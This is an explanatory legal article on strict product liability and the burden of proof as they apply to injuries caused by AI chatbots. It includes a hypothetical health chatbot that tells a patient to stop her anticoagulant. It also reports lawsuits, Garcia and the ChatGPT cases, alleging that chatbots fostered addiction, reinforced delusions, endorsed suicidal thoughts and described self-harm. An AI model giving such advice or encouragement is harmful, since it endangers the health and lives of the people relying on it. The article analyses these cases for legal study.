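# Strict product liability for harm caused by AI systems, and where the shift in the burden of proof fails

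## What must an injured person prove, and who bears the burden?

Tort law is the branch of civil law that lets an injured person recover money from whoever is legally responsible for the injury. The claimant (the person suing) usually has to prove negligence, meaning that the defendant failed to take reasonable care. Strict liability does not require that proof. Under strict product liability, which American courts developed for manufactured goods in the mid-twentieth century, commercial sellers and distributors must pay for injuries caused by defects in their products, even if they were careful.

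Families have already sued AI companies over suicides that they attribute to chatbots, but the kind of liability that governs such claims is still unsettled. In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the Yale law professor Ketan Ramakrishnan writes that negligence is the only tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers under existing American law. He notes that no state court has clearly resolved whether software is a product or a service. The answer determines what an injured person has to prove, and the companies that built the system hold much of the evidence.

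### The elements of the two claims

To win a negligence claim, the claimant must prove all four of its elements: the defendant owed the claimant a duty of care, the defendant breached that duty, the breach caused the injury, and the injury is damage of a kind the law compensates. Duty is seldom in doubt when an activity creates a foreseeable risk of physical injury, though it is much narrower for purely financial or emotional harm. Breach is usually the expensive element to prove. Under the Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 1221. Negligence* (2003), one of the state's standard jury instructions, jurors weigh what the company knew or should have known about the likelihood and severity of harm against the burden of preventing it. A claimant therefore needs evidence of what the company knew and what it could have done to prevent the harm.

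Under strict product liability, an injured person must prove causation and damage, as in negligence, but must 
show that a product was defective rather than that the defendant breached a duty. The classic statement of the rule is section 402A of the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, a 1965 summary of the law that does not bind courts but that most states have adopted. The rule applies even where "the seller has exercised all possible care", according to the text in CALI's *Product Liability Based on Dangerous or Defective Condition*, a chapter of a free legal casebook. It also applies where the injured person bought nothing from that seller.

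| Negligence | Strict product liability |
|---|---|
| **Duty:** the defendant owed the claimant reasonable care | **Product:** the defendant sold or distributed a product as a business |
| **Breach:** the defendant failed to take reasonable care | **Defect:** the product was defective when it left the defendant's hands |
| **Causation:** the breach caused the injury | **Causation:** the defect caused the injury |
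| **Damage:** the claimant suffered a harm that the law compensates | **Damage:** the claimant suffered physical injury or damage to property |

California's jury instructions show how close negligence and strict liability claims are in product cases. Under *CACI No. 1220. Negligence* (2003), the claimant must prove that the defendant made or supplied the product, that it was negligent in doing so, that the claimant suffered harm, and that the negligence was a substantial factor in causing the harm. The list for a manufacturing defect, in *CACI No. 1201. Strict Liability* (2025), is nearly the same, but requires proof of a defect instead of negligence. In a line made well known by the Supreme Court of California's *Barker v. Lull Engineering Co* (1978), the legal scholar Page Keeton wrote that the claimant no longer has to impugn the maker but is still "required to impugn the product".

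The American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law Third, Torts*, which replaced section 402A, sorts defects into three kinds. A unit has a manufacturing defect when it departs from the product's intended design, like the one soda bottle in ten thousand that explodes. A product has a design defect when its design makes every unit dangerous, like an earth-moving machine without rear-view mirrors. A product has a warning defect when missing or inadequate instructions or warnings leave it dangerous, like a telescope whose instructions do not properly explain how to attach the sun filter.

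Liability is strictest for manufacturing defects. The law professor Catherine Sharkey explains in *Products Liability for Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that most courts now apply some form of risk-benefit or reasonableness test to design and warning defects, which brings back part of the inquiry into fault that strict liability was supposed to remove.

The wording of the rule limits it in two ways. First, an injury does not prove a defect, since products that work as they should can still harm people. Open Casebook's *Products Liability* gives the example of a driver who crashes a car that has no defect into a bicycle shop. Second, the rule covers only those who sell or distribute products as a business, so someone who sells an old car to a neighbour is liable only for negligence.

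### How companies build a deployed AI system

In conventional software, a programmer writes the instructions, so if the program gives a dangerous answer, an engineer can in principle find the lines that produced it. In machine learning, developers instead gather data that represent a problem, and a training procedure fits a mathematical model to those data, as *Liability Regimes in the Age of AI* (Fernández Llorca, Charisi and colleagues, 2022) describes.

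Most of today's chatbots rest on a foundation model, a general-purpose model on which companies build many different applications. The model is a function that turns inputs into outputs using an enormous array of numbers called weights. Ramakrishnan describes how training sets these weights. They start more or less at random. A learning algorithm then takes a piece of text, such as "The cat sat on a", compares the model's prediction of the next word with the actual next word, and adjusts the weights to make the next prediction slightly better. It repeats this over a vast quantity of text, much of it from the internet. Engineers choose the data, the training method and the model's overall structure, but nobody writes a rule about, for example, when a patient may stop taking a medicine. The model's output on that subject comes from the weights, which people cannot read as they would read a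 program.

A claimant may struggle even with full access to the company's files. Fernández Llorca and colleagues argue that even an expert with the documentation, training data and logs would face serious technical difficulty in proving fault or defect.

Several companies may also be involved between the training run and the injury. The developer trains the base model. A fine-tuner changes the model's behaviour by training it on additional data, such as questions paired with good answers. The deployer offers the finished system to users. It often accesses the model through an application programming interface (API), which lets one company's software send requests to another's, and it may add a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that steer the model's replies. The injured person may be a user or a bystander who never used the system.

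One company can fill several of these roles, but they are often divided between companies. Gabison and Xian (2025), in *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems*, found that businesses selling AI agents largely get their models from outside providers or derive them from open-source projects. Developers' control over their models also varies. A developer that keeps its weights private can cut off a customer's access, even to a version the customer has fine-tuned, but the developer of an open-weight model cannot, because anyone can download, run and alter it.

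In a hypothetical case, a developer trains a foundation model and sells access to it. A second company fine-tunes the model on medical conversations. A third company, which makes software for clinics, builds a health chatbot on the fine-tuned model and writes a system prompt telling it to refer questions about prescriptions to a clinician. It places the chatbot in a clinic's patient app, under a notice that it does not replace medical advice. One patient takes an anticoagulant, a medicine that prevents blood clots, because her irregular heartbeat puts her at risk of a stroke. She asks the chatbot about bruises on her arms, and it replies that she can stop the tablets until the bruises fade. She stops, and nine days later she has a stroke. The app has stored the conversation. When engineers later enter the same question many times, the chatbot usually gives the correct answer, which is to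 keep taking the tablets and call the clinic.

If the patient sues the fine-tuner in negligence, she has to show what a reasonable company would have done, which might include testing the model on questions about stopping medicines, and that this company did less. If she sues in strict product liability, she doesn't have to prove that the company acted unreasonably, but she must establish that the chatbot, or the model inside it, is a product and that it was defective. In either case, she must also prove that stopping the tablets caused her stroke, although patients who never miss a dose also have strokes. If she had been driving when she had the stroke and hit a cyclist, he would have to prove the same things as a bystander, without a stored conversation of his own to use as evidence.

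### The burdens of production and persuasion

"Burden of proof" covers two duties. The burden of production is the duty to bring enough evidence on a point for a jury to consider it. If the party brings too little, the judge decides the point against that party. The burden of persuasion is the duty to convince the court, and it determines who loses when the evidence is closely balanced.

The U.S. Supreme Court case *Schaffer v. Weast* (2005) shows how the burden of persuasion can decide a case. Brian Schaffer's parents thought their school district's special education plan for him was inadequate, so they moved him to a private school and sought the tuition from the district. The hearing judge found the evidence close, placed the burden on the parents and ruled for the district. After a federal court held that the district bore the burden, the same judge reconsidered, found the evidence in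 "equipoise" and ruled for the parents. The Supreme Court put the burden back on the party seeking relief, which it called the ordinary default.

In most civil cases, the party with the burden of persuasion must meet a standard called preponderance of the evidence. The Ninth Circuit's *Burden of Proof*, a model instruction for federal juries, defines it as "more probably true than not true". Any probability above 50 percent is enough, but at exactly 50 percent that party loses. According to the U.S. Supreme Court's *E.M.D. Sales, Inc. v. Carrera* (2025), the standard is this low because it divides the risk of a mistaken verdict roughly equally between the two sides.

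In both cases, the Court considered the argument that the side holding the evidence should carry more of the burden, which matters a great deal for AI. In *E.M.D. Sales*, employees wanted their employer held to a higher standard of proof, partly because the employer controlled much of the evidence, and the Court refused. In *Schaffer*, the Court called a version of the argument the parents' most plausible one, but answered that federal law already gave them access to the school's records and a right to an independent expert evaluation. The patient in the chatbot case has no comparable rights, so she would have to obtain the companies' records through the lawsuit itself and pay for her own expert.

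The burden of proof rarely acts as a tie-breaker, though, because very few cases end in an exact balance, as the Court remarked in *Schaffer*. The cost of getting to trial probably matters more often. Ramakrishnan expects that claimants will generally be able to find enough evidence of negligence to reach a jury when a chatbot's conduct is egregious. But he worries that the cost of the search and the uncertain outcome lower the settlements claimants can get and may stop some from suing.

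### Three ways to ease the claimant's proof

A court or legislature that finds the claimant's task too heavy can remove an element of the claim, reverse the burden of proof on it, or allow the jury to infer it. These options lead to different results when evidence is missing. Suppose nobody at trial can establish whether the fine-tuner tested its model on questions about stopping medicines, and the patient has no other evidence of carelessness. Under ordinary negligence rules, she loses on breach. If the law removes breach as an element, she doesn't need that evidence. If it reverses the burden, the fine-tuner loses on breach. If it allows an inference from the chatbot's answer, the jury hears the case and may find for either side.

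Under strict product liability, the claimant need not prove that the seller was negligent, and the seller of a defective product cannot escape liability by proving that it tested the product carefully. The claimant must still prove that the product was defective, so how much the rule helps depends on how hard that is to prove. Some forms of strict liability go further. For an abnormally dangerous activity such as blasting, the claimant need not show any defect, only that the danger for which the law imposes liability has materialised.

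*Barker*, the California case, is an example of reversal of the burden of proof. Ray Barker was filling in for the regular operator of a high-lift loader on a steep slope. When his load of lumber began to tip, co-workers shouted to him to jump. He did, and a falling piece of lumber struck him. His experts testified that the loader should have had stabilising arms, a roll bar and seat belts. The maker's experts disputed each point and blamed his inexperience. The jury found for the defendants by ten to two.

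The Supreme Court of California reversed that judgment because of a faulty jury instruction, and it also shifted part of the burden of proof. A claimant must still prove that the product's design caused the injury, but the maker must then prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. The court reasoned that the maker knows most about technical matters such as the feasibility and cost of other designs. Because the burden of persuasion shifts, the maker has to convince the jury and not just produce some evidence. Other states are less generous to claimants. In Texas, for example, a claimant who alleges a design defect must prove that a safer alternative design existed.

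A rebuttable presumption reverses the burden of proof only after the claimant proves a certain fact. The court then treats a second fact as proved unless the defendant disproves it. For example, a law might require courts to presume that a model was defective if the company fails to hand over its test records.

Inference is the mildest of the three, because the burden of persuasion stays with the claimant. Under the malfunction doctrine, a jury can find a defect from some failures alone. Ramakrishnan would bring a similar rule into negligence. If a model behaves in a way that would be a crime or an intentional wrong if a human did it, or that flouts clear expectations of safety, the claimant would meet the burden of production on breach without an expert or internal documents. The jury could still find for the company. He also mentions a stronger version that shifts the burden of persuasion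 to the defendant, which makes it a reversal rather than an inference.

Some courts do not accept even the mild version. In *Ford Motor Co. v. Ledesma*, a 2007 decision that CALI reprints, a man lost control of a nearly new pickup truck whose rear axle assembly had come apart. He blamed a manufacturing defect, while Ford argued that the collision had caused the damage. The jury sided with the driver, but the Supreme Court of Texas ordered a new trial because nobody had asked the jurors whether the truck departed from Ford's specifications. The court explained that in Texas a malfunction alone is generally not sufficient proof of a defect. The claimant has to identify a specific defect and rule out other causes. If a court took that approach to the health chatbot, the stored conversation would not be enough. The patient would need an expert who could identify what was wrong with the model,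 even though no person wrote its answers.

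## What did mid-century product liability change, and what did it leave to be proved?

In the nineteenth century, people injured by a product often had no claim against its manufacturer, because courts applied a rule called privity of contract, which allowed only someone who had a contract with the manufacturer to sue it. Rothstein and Coleman (2022), in *Differentiating Strict Products Liability's Cost-Benefit Analysis from Negligence*, trace the rule to *Winterbottom v. Wright*, an English decision of 1842 that American courts followed. As manufacturers came to sell through independent retailers, most consumers had a contract only with the shop. New York's highest court largely abandoned the rule for negligence claims in *MacPherson v. Buick Motor Co* (1916), in which a driver blamed a defective wheel for throwing him out of his car. After that, people could sue a manufacturer without having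 a contract with it, but they had to prove that the manufacturer had been careless.

### *Escola* and the two inferences

Gladys Escola, a waitress in California, was putting bottles of Coca-Cola in a refrigerator when one exploded in her hand, cutting through blood vessels, nerves and muscles. Another employee threw the pieces away, so no expert could examine them. According to a history of the case, *Escola v. Coca Cola Bottling Co*, workers' compensation paid her $42.60, which did not cover her medical bills and lost wages. She sued the bottler for negligence, and a jury awarded her $2,900.

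In *Escola v. Coca Cola Bottling Co* (1944), a plaintiff injured when a bottle exploded at a restaurant admitted that she could not show any specific careless act. She relied on res ipsa loquitur (Latin for "the thing speaks for itself"), a doctrine that allows a jury to infer negligence from the accident itself. A majority of the California Supreme Court upheld the verdict in her favor. The evidence suggested that nobody at the restaurant had damaged the bottle, and sound bottles do not usually explode, so the jury could infer that the bottle was already defective when it arrived.

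The second inference, from the defect to carelessness, was harder. Either the bottler had put in too much gas, which would not usually happen if it took care, or the glass had a flaw. An engineer from the glassmaker testified that the company tested about one bottle in 600 at 450 pounds per square inch, at least nine times the normal pressure, and that its tests were "pretty near" infallible. The majority concluded that a careful bottler could also have found a flaw in the glass. The bottler presented evidence of its precautions, but the majority left the jury to decide whether they were enough.

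Justice Roger Traynor agreed with the result but would have dropped the second inference. He argued that if a jury can find negligence despite strong evidence of care, the manufacturer is in effect already liable without negligence, and courts should say so openly. He proposed that a manufacturer should be liable whenever a defect in its product injures someone, if it marketed the product knowing that people would use it without inspecting it. No other judge joined his opinion. Escola would still have needed the first inference under his rule, because Traynor excluded injuries that "cannot be traced to the product as it reached the market".

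### From warranty to tort

Courts also reached liability without negligence through the law of sales. A sale of goods usually carries an implied warranty of merchantability, an unspoken promise that the goods are fit for their ordinary purpose. A seller who breaks that promise is liable even if it was careful. But because the warranty was part of a contract, someone who had not bought the goods could not normally rely on it, and the seller could try to exclude it in the small print.

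Both problems arose in the New Jersey Supreme Court's *Henningsen v. Bloomfield Motors, Inc.* (1960). In May 1955 Claus Henningsen bought a Plymouth, made by Chrysler, as a present for his wife, Helen. Ten days after delivery, when the car had gone 468 miles, she was driving at about 20 miles per hour on a smooth road. She heard something crack, the steering wheel spun in her hands, and the car hit a brick wall. The car was too badly damaged for anyone to establish whether any part of the steering had been defective. The trial judge dismissed the negligence claims for lack of evidence but sent the warranty claims to the jury, which found for the couple.

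Chrysler pointed out that it had sold the car to a dealer, not to the Henningsens. It also relied on 65 lines of fine print on the back of the purchase order, which limited its obligation to replacing defective parts within 90 days or 4,000 miles. The court rejected both defences. It held that a new car carries an implied warranty that protects the buyer, the buyer's family and anyone else who uses the car with the buyer's permission, and it struck down the disclaimer as contrary to public policy. It did not decide whether bystanders could claim.

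Helen Henningsen therefore did not have to prove negligence or a contract of her own. She still had to show that the car was unfit for normal driving and that this caused the crash. An insurance inspector testified that something in the steering must have broken, but the court conceded that his opinion carried little weight. It was persuaded instead by the circumstances, since the car was new, she was driving normally, and nothing outside the car explained the swerve. It let the jury infer both the defect and causation, which was more generous than the approach the Supreme Court of Texas later took in *Ledesma*.

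Three years later, Traynor got the chance to make his proposal law. William Greenman's wife had given him a Shopsmith, a combined saw, drill and lathe. While he was using it, a piece of wood flew out of the machine and struck him on the forehead. His experts testified that inadequate screws had let ordinary vibration loosen the machine's grip on the wood, and that better fastenings existed. A jury awarded him $65,000 against the manufacturer, which objected that he had waited too long to notify it of his warranty claim.

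In *Greenman v. Yuba Power Products, Inc.* (1963), Traynor held for a unanimous California Supreme Court that the notice requirement suited the parties to a sale but not an injured consumer who had never dealt with the manufacturer. More importantly, he held that Greenman did not need a warranty at all, because a manufacturer is strictly liable in tort for injuries caused by defects in its products. Greenman did not have to prove negligence, a contract, timely notice or reliance on the manufacturer's brochure. He did have to prove that he was using the machine as intended and that a defect he was unaware of had injured him. In *Luque v. McLean* (1972), a case about a lawnmower, the same court held that claimants need not prove they were unaware of the defect.

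Greenman could probably have won without the new rule. The court observed that the jury could reasonably have found negligence on his evidence. An expert who shows that the screws were too weak and that better ones were available has already proved much of what a claim of careless design requires.

### What section 402A left in place

In 1965 the American Law Institute put a version of this rule into section 402A of its *Restatement (Second) of Torts*. Like *Greenman*, it freed claimants from proving negligence or a contract with the seller. It applied to retailers and distributors as well as manufacturers, provided the product reached the user without substantial change.

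Section 402A also required that the defect make the product "unreasonably dangerous". An official comment explained that this meant more dangerous than an ordinary consumer would expect, which is the source of the consumer expectations test. The Supreme Court of California rejected the requirement in *Cronin v. J. B. E. Olson Corp* (1972), a case in which a flawed metal fastening in a bread truck broke in an accident and the sliding trays pushed the driver through the windshield. The court later explained in *Barker* that it did not want plaintiffs like him to have to prove both a defect and unreasonable danger. It also worried that manufacturers would escape liability for dangers that the public had come to expect.

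None of these courts made manufacturers pay merely because people were hurt using their products. Escola had evidence that the bottle was defective on delivery, Helen Henningsen had evidence that her new car had failed in normal use, and Greenman had experts who identified the weak screws. Rothstein and Coleman note that American courts have continued to disfavour absolute liability, under which proof of harm and causation would be enough. The patient in the health chatbot case would not win merely by proving that she followed its advice and had a stroke.

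### Do the reasons depend on a physical product?

Traynor set out most of the reasons for strict product liability in *Escola*, and the court in *Greenman* relied on them without restating them. He had factories in mind, but most of his reasons do not depend on the product being a physical object.

One reason for strict liability was the difficulty of proof. Traynor wrote that manufacturing processes are often valuable secrets, and that an injured person can seldom identify the cause of a defect or refute the manufacturer's evidence of care. This applies at least as well to an AI model, whose training data and test results are usually in the developer's hands. But Traynor assumed that the bottler understood its own process, while an AI developer knows how it trained its model but may be unable to explain why the model gave a particular answer. This is a good reason not to make the patient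 prove negligence, but it also means that shifting the burden to the developer may not produce an explanation.

Another reason was that the manufacturer can spread the loss. An injury can ruin one person, but a manufacturer can insure against many injuries and include the cost in its prices. Spreading the loss this way requires revenue and an insurable risk, but not a physical product. A company that charges thousands of clinics for a chatbot could do it. A developer that gives away an open-weight model has no price to raise, although it may earn money in other ways.

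Traynor also expected strict liability to make products safer, because manufacturers can anticipate some hazards and stop others from recurring. The bottler had no control over a bottle after delivering it, but a company that runs a chatbot on its own servers can change it after every reported injury. In terms of control, the argument is therefore stronger for hosted software than for bottles. It is weaker for open-weight models, because the developer cannot recall downloaded copies.

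The courts were also concerned about consumers' trust. Buyers could not inspect mass-produced goods, and manufacturers used advertising to win their confidence. In *Greenman*, Traynor reasoned that by putting its product on the market, the manufacturer had implied that the machine would safely do the jobs it was built for. A clinic's health chatbot also has a fairly clear purpose, but it is harder to say what a foundation model was built to do when other companies can turn it into a tutor, a coding assistant or a medical adviser.

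SCOCAblog's *The platform is the product* (2026), which argues for applying product liability to social media, holds that "tangibility was never the point". It argues that services fall outside product liability because they usually involve a direct relationship between provider and customer, which makes negligence easier to prove. A platform that runs the same software for billions of people has no such relationship with them. The trial court in *K.G.M. v. Meta*, a California case about social media addiction, disagreed. It said product liability was created in "a different era to solve different problems" and thought negligence better suited to the new technology.

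The reasons for strict liability do not settle that disagreement, because courts have never applied them everywhere they fit. A hospital can insure itself and usually knows far more than its patients about what went wrong, but courts did not extend the same reasoning to services, as Rothstein and Coleman point out.

### How *Barker* reversed the burden for designs

These reasons apply better to a single defective bottle than to a defective design. A cracked bottle differs from the others on the production line, so a court can identify the defect by comparison. If a manufacturer builds every loader to the same design, the court has no better loader to use for comparison and needs some other standard.

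In *Barker*, the Supreme Court of California approved two tests for design defects. Under the consumer expectations test, the burden of proof stays with the claimant. The Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 1203. Strict Liability* (2025) requires proof that the product was less safe than ordinary consumers would have expected when used or misused in an intended or reasonably foreseeable way. Claimants can often prove this with circumstantial evidence, even when the accident has made it impossible to identify the specific defect. Because consumers may have no idea how safe a product could be, the court added a risk-utility test, which California calls the risk-benefit test. Under that test, the manufacturer bears the burden of persuasion.

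The Judicial Council of California turned that second test into jury instruction CACI No. 1204, whose title includes the words "Shifting Burden of Proof." If the claimant proves three facts, the jury must find for her unless the defendant proves a fourth. The table applies the instruction to the patient's claim against the company that fine-tuned the health chatbot's model, assuming the model counts as a product.

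| Fact | Who must prove it | In the chatbot case |
|---|---|---|
| The defendant made, distributed or sold the product | Claimant | The fine-tuner supplied the model |
| The claimant suffered harm | Claimant | The patient had a stroke |
| The product's design was a substantial factor in causing the harm | Claimant | The model's design contributed to the wrong answer, and stopping the tablets contributed to the stroke |
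| The benefits of the design outweigh its risks | Defendant | The model's usefulness to patients outweighs the danger of wrong answers like this one |

On the fourth fact, jurors consider how serious and how likely the potential harm was, whether a safer design was feasible, and what that design's cost and disadvantages would have been. The court in *Barker* gave the example of moving a car's fuel tank, which might prevent one explosion but cause more injuries in more common kinds of crash. The fine-tuner could make a similar argument about a filter that blocks every question about stopping a medicine. The filter would have prevented the wrong answer, but it might also keep other patients from learning that they urgently need to stop. If the evidence on the two designs is evenly balanced, the patient wins on this point.

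The burden shifts only after the claimant has proved the third fact, which may be the hardest part of her case. Plaintiff Magazine's *Products-liability jury instructions*, a guide for claimants' lawyers, calls CACI 1204 "a tougher path to a plaintiff's verdict" than the consumer expectations test, despite the shift. Jurors applying the consumer test can draw on their own experience of how a product should behave, whereas a claimant under CACI 1204 will in practice often need an expert to answer the manufacturer's evidence about alternative designs.

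The court in *Barker* identified two differences between weighing a design's risks against its benefits and testing for negligence, though it accepted that much of the evidence would be similar. The jury judges the product rather than the manufacturer's conduct, so proof of reasonable precautions is no defence. It also judges the design with hindsight. A company might escape a negligence claim by showing that nobody could have known of a danger when it released its model, but under *Barker* the jury can still count that danger against the design. Rothstein and Coleman also reject critics' argument that weighing risks against benefits amounts to negligence, and describe five possible standards that weigh costs and benefits but are stricter than negligence.

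### The Third Restatement's return to fault

The American Law Institute moved the other way in 1998 with its *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability*, which kept strict liability for manufacturing defects but based liability for designs and warnings on reasonableness. In a 2022 review for the journal Jotwell, the law professor Gregory Keating explains that a claimant in a design case must propose a feasible alternative design and prove that it would have prevented her injury and struck a better balance between risks and benefits. The test counts only foreseeable risks. It would therefore place on the patient much of the burden of proof that *Barker* would place on the fine-tuner.

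The change followed a shift in the kinds of cases claimants brought. Sharkey explains that manufacturing defects dominated when the Institute adopted section 402A, but that claimants increasingly sued over complex products that caused injuries even when built exactly as planned. She considers the argument for strict liability weaker for such products. Many academics also distrusted the consumer expectations test. A 1991 study for the Institute, which Keating quotes, objected to relying on "the uninformed safety expectations of uninformed consumers".

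Courts followed only in part. Sharkey reports that few adopted the strict requirement of an alternative design. According to Keating, most states have declined to make risk-utility the only test. In *Denny v. Ford Motor Co*, for example, a sport utility vehicle passed the risk-utility test because its high, narrow build made it useful off the road. But it failed the consumer expectations test because the same build made it unstable on ordinary roads, and the manufacturer was liable. New Jersey, where *Henningsen* was decided, now has a model jury charge on a "reasonable safer design" test, which New Jersey Courts describe as a limited balancing of costs and benefits.

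Failure-to-warn claims have an element of fault even in California. Under the Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 1205. Strict Liability*, the claimant must show that the risk was known or knowable from the scientific knowledge of the time. A developer that could not have discovered a danger is therefore not liable for failing to warn of it, though it may still be liable for the design.

### Was section 402A about factory errors or malfunctions?

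The Third Restatement rests on the usual account of this history, in which the drafters of section 402A had manufacturing defects in mind, like the flaw in Escola's bottle, and courts later stretched the rule to cover designs. If that account is right, limiting strict liability to units that depart from the intended design restores the rule's original scope. Sharkey gives roughly this account.

Mark Geistfeld, a law professor at New York University, disputes this. In earlier work that Keating reviews, he traced the consumer expectations test to warranty law rather than negligence. In 2026 he argued that section 402A itself created a tort warranty against malfunctions. Unlike a contractual warranty, it did not depend on privity or notice, and a seller could not disclaim it. On this reading, a product is defective if it performs more dangerously than consumers expect, even if no one can find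 a departure from its design.

The early cases give him considerable support. Helen Henningsen won on a warranty theory without identifying a broken part, and Traynor's reasoning about the jobs the Shopsmith was built to do is close to a warranty. *Greenman* also fits the usual account poorly, because the screws were partly a design problem. Traynor did write in that case that contract warranties no longer governed the manufacturer's liability. But this is compatible with a warranty imposed by tort law, and he had pointed out in *Escola* that actions for breach of warranty were originally tort actions.

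Keating finds much of the historical argument persuasive but thinks Geistfeld goes too far in reducing product liability to warranty. In his view, the law combines ideas from contract and tort that sometimes conflict, as *Denny* shows. He also doubts that Geistfeld's proposed standard for designs, the expectations of a well-informed consumer, would give courts enough guidance, since well-informed people want different amounts of safety.

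For AI, the choice between the two readings affects what a claimant must prove. If a defect is a departure from the intended design, the court must decide what the developer intended. Geistfeld warns that developers intend their safety measures to prevent harm, so every failure would count as a departure, a result he calls a "perfection tax". If a defect is a malfunction, the court would compare the chatbot's answer with what patients could reasonably expect, given what the app's notice told them about the chatbot's limits.

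## Is an AI system a product, and has it been sold or distributed?

A court must decide that a chatbot is a product, and that the defendant sold or distributed it, before it asks whether the chatbot was defective. Neither point is disputed when a bottle explodes, but both are open to argument with AI systems. Courts disagree about whether software is a product, and a model can do harm even if the company that built it never gives anyone a copy.

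### Goods, services and information

The Third Restatement defines a product as tangible personal property that a business distributes for use or consumption. A service is not a product, even when a business sells it. The definition can also include intangible things if they are distributed and used much like physical goods. SCOCAblog gives the example of electricity, which a California appeals court treated as a product in 1985.

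Software built into a machine poses little difficulty because a claimant can sue over the machine. The health chatbot is harder to classify because, although the patient has the clinic's app on her phone, the model runs on a company's servers and sends her only text. According to *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026), an article on a University of Minnesota law journals site, courts have typically viewed software as a service, and it is unclear whether they will extend strict product liability to language models.

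Courts do not usually treat the information in a text as a product either. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people needed liver transplants after eating wild mushrooms they had picked with the help of an encyclopedia. The federal appeals court for the Ninth Circuit held that the publisher was not strictly liable, because the ideas in a book are not a product. Other courts had held the makers of aeronautical charts strictly liable, but the Ninth Circuit reasoned that a pilot uses a chart as a tool, like a compass, while the encyclopedia was like a book on how to use a compass.

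The health chatbot resembles both a book and a pilot's chart. The patient reads its answer and can decide whether to believe it, as she could with a book. But she also relies on it to work out what to do in her own case, which is closer to how a pilot uses a chart.

The patient might avoid the problem by suing over the software rather than its output. In *Hardin v. PDX, Inc.* (2014), a case that SCOCAblog cites, the defendant's software printed information about medicines for pharmacy customers. The claimant argued that the defective product was the program, not the information it produced, and a California appeals court allowed her claim to continue. The patient could likewise argue that the model is the defective product and that the sentence about her tablets is only evidence of the defect.

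### Ride-hailing apps and social media

Most of the relevant rulings concern ride-hailing apps and social media platforms. Courts have reached opposite conclusions about the same software in decisions that SCOCAblog and Ramakrishnan cite.

| Software | Court | Is it a product? |
|---|---|---|
| Uber's app | Two California trial courts, 2020 and 2022 | No, its main purpose is to provide a transport service |
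| Uber's app | Federal trial court applying California law, 2024 | Yes |
| Snapchat | Federal trial court applying California law, 2023 | No |
| Snapchat | California trial court, 2024 | Left open at the first stage of the case |
| Facebook, Instagram, Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube | California trial court, 2023 | No |
| The same five platforms | Federal trial court in California, 2023 | Some of their features can be |
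| Lyft's app | Missouri appeals court, 2025 | Yes |

Only the last of these decisions, *Rochelle Ameer v. Lyft, Inc* (2025), comes from an appeals court, the Missouri Court of Appeals. A Lyft driver was killed in a carjacking after responding to a ride request that someone had made anonymously and fraudulently through the app as a trap. According to Illinois Lawyer Now's *Missouri State Appellate Panel Allows Plaintiff to State a Claim* (2025), his mother alleged that the app was defective because it did not verify riders' identity, age and location or analyse its data for signs of fraud. The trial court dismissed her claims, but the Court of Appeals reinstated them, with one judge dissenting in part.

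A ride in someone's car is a service, so the ruling treats the app as separate from the ride it arranges. The court was deciding a motion to dismiss, so it assumed that the facts alleged by the driver's mother were true and decided only whether the law would allow a claim based on them. She still has to prove that the app was defective and that the defect was connected to his death.

The federal judge in the social media litigation took a narrower approach, examining a platform's features one at a time without deciding whether the whole platform is a product. She asked whether people distribute and use each feature much as they do physical goods. Parental controls, tools for limiting session length and filters that alter a user's appearance could all qualify as products. Under this approach, a claimant must identify the feature that caused the harm.

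The California judge who considered the same platforms rejected all the product claims. She reasoned that a platform is intangible and that each person uses it differently, which would make the tests for a defective design hard to apply. She compared treating the platforms as products to fitting "a four-dimensional peg into a three-dimensional hole". SCOCAblog replies that the company gives everyone the same software and personalises only what each user sees, and that a hammer is still a product whether its owner uses it to build a house or hang a picture.

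That reply also applies to chatbots, up to a point. The fine-tuner's model has the same weights for every patient, and SCOCAblog says that an AI medical app is a product because it replaces human judgment with a mass-distributed system. But the patient's injury came from one answer in one conversation, and the same model usually answers her question correctly. Separating the software from its output is much harder here than with a parental control.

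The claimant in *K.G.M. v. Meta*, one of the California cases, went to trial in negligence after the ruling against the product claims. In March 2026 the jury, which did not consider those claims, found that Meta and YouTube had been negligent in designing addictive features that harmed young users. A claimant can therefore win against a software company without establishing that its software is a product, but she has to prove negligence. SCOCAblog points to internal documents and whistleblower reports about what social media companies knew. A ruling that a chatbot is a service would hurt a claimant more if she had no similar evidence about the AI company, because negligence would be harder to prove.

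### *Garcia* and the first ruling on a chatbot

The first major ruling on a chatbot came in *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc.* (2025), in the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida. Megan Garcia's son, Sewell Setzer III, was 14 when he downloaded Character.AI, an app that lets users talk to chatbots that imitate fictional characters, celebrities and others. According to his mother's complaint, he became addicted to the app within a couple of months and withdrew from his family and his basketball team. He died by suicide in February 2024, moments after exchanging messages with one of the chatbots. Garcia sued Character Technologies, its founders and Google, which had licensed the company's technology.

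The defendants argued that Character.AI was a service, relying on the prevailing view that software is not a product (McWaters and Stubblefield, 2026). The judge accepted that courts do not generally treat ideas, words or information as products. But she held that Character.AI was a product to the extent that the claims arose from defects in the app "rather than ideas or expressions within the app". The defects Garcia alleged included the lack of age checks and of a way to report problems.

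In *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, the law professor Eric Goldman calls this distinction illusory, because nobody can discuss what is wrong with an app without discussing what it does. He would never treat intangible things as products. He also argues that an app cannot be defective for lacking age checks, because the First Amendment's protection of speech prevents the government from requiring them online.

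The last argument was too broad. In June 2025, a month after the ruling, the U.S. Supreme Court upheld a Texas law that requires pornographic websites to check their visitors' ages. Goldman's view that intangible things are never products is also hard to reconcile with the treatment of electricity. But his objection to the distinction itself is serious, and it applies more strongly to the health chatbot than to Character.AI. A lawyer can describe a missing age check without quoting any conversations. The patient could argue that the health app was defective because it lacked a safeguard to pass questions about prescriptions to a clinician. But that safeguard matters only because the advice was wrong, so a court might conclude that she is really suing over information.

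*Garcia* does not bind other courts because it is a federal trial judge's decision, and no appeals court had reviewed it when Character Technologies and Google agreed to settle the case in January 2026.

### The ChatGPT cases

A larger test is under way in California, where *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) groups twelve lawsuits against OpenAI from four counties under one judge in the San Francisco Superior Court. The claimants allege that ChatGPT reinforced delusions, endorsed suicidal thoughts and told people how to harm themselves, according to The National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). In one of the twelve, *Raine v. OpenAI*, the claimants argue that ChatGPT was less safe than an ordinary customer would expect.

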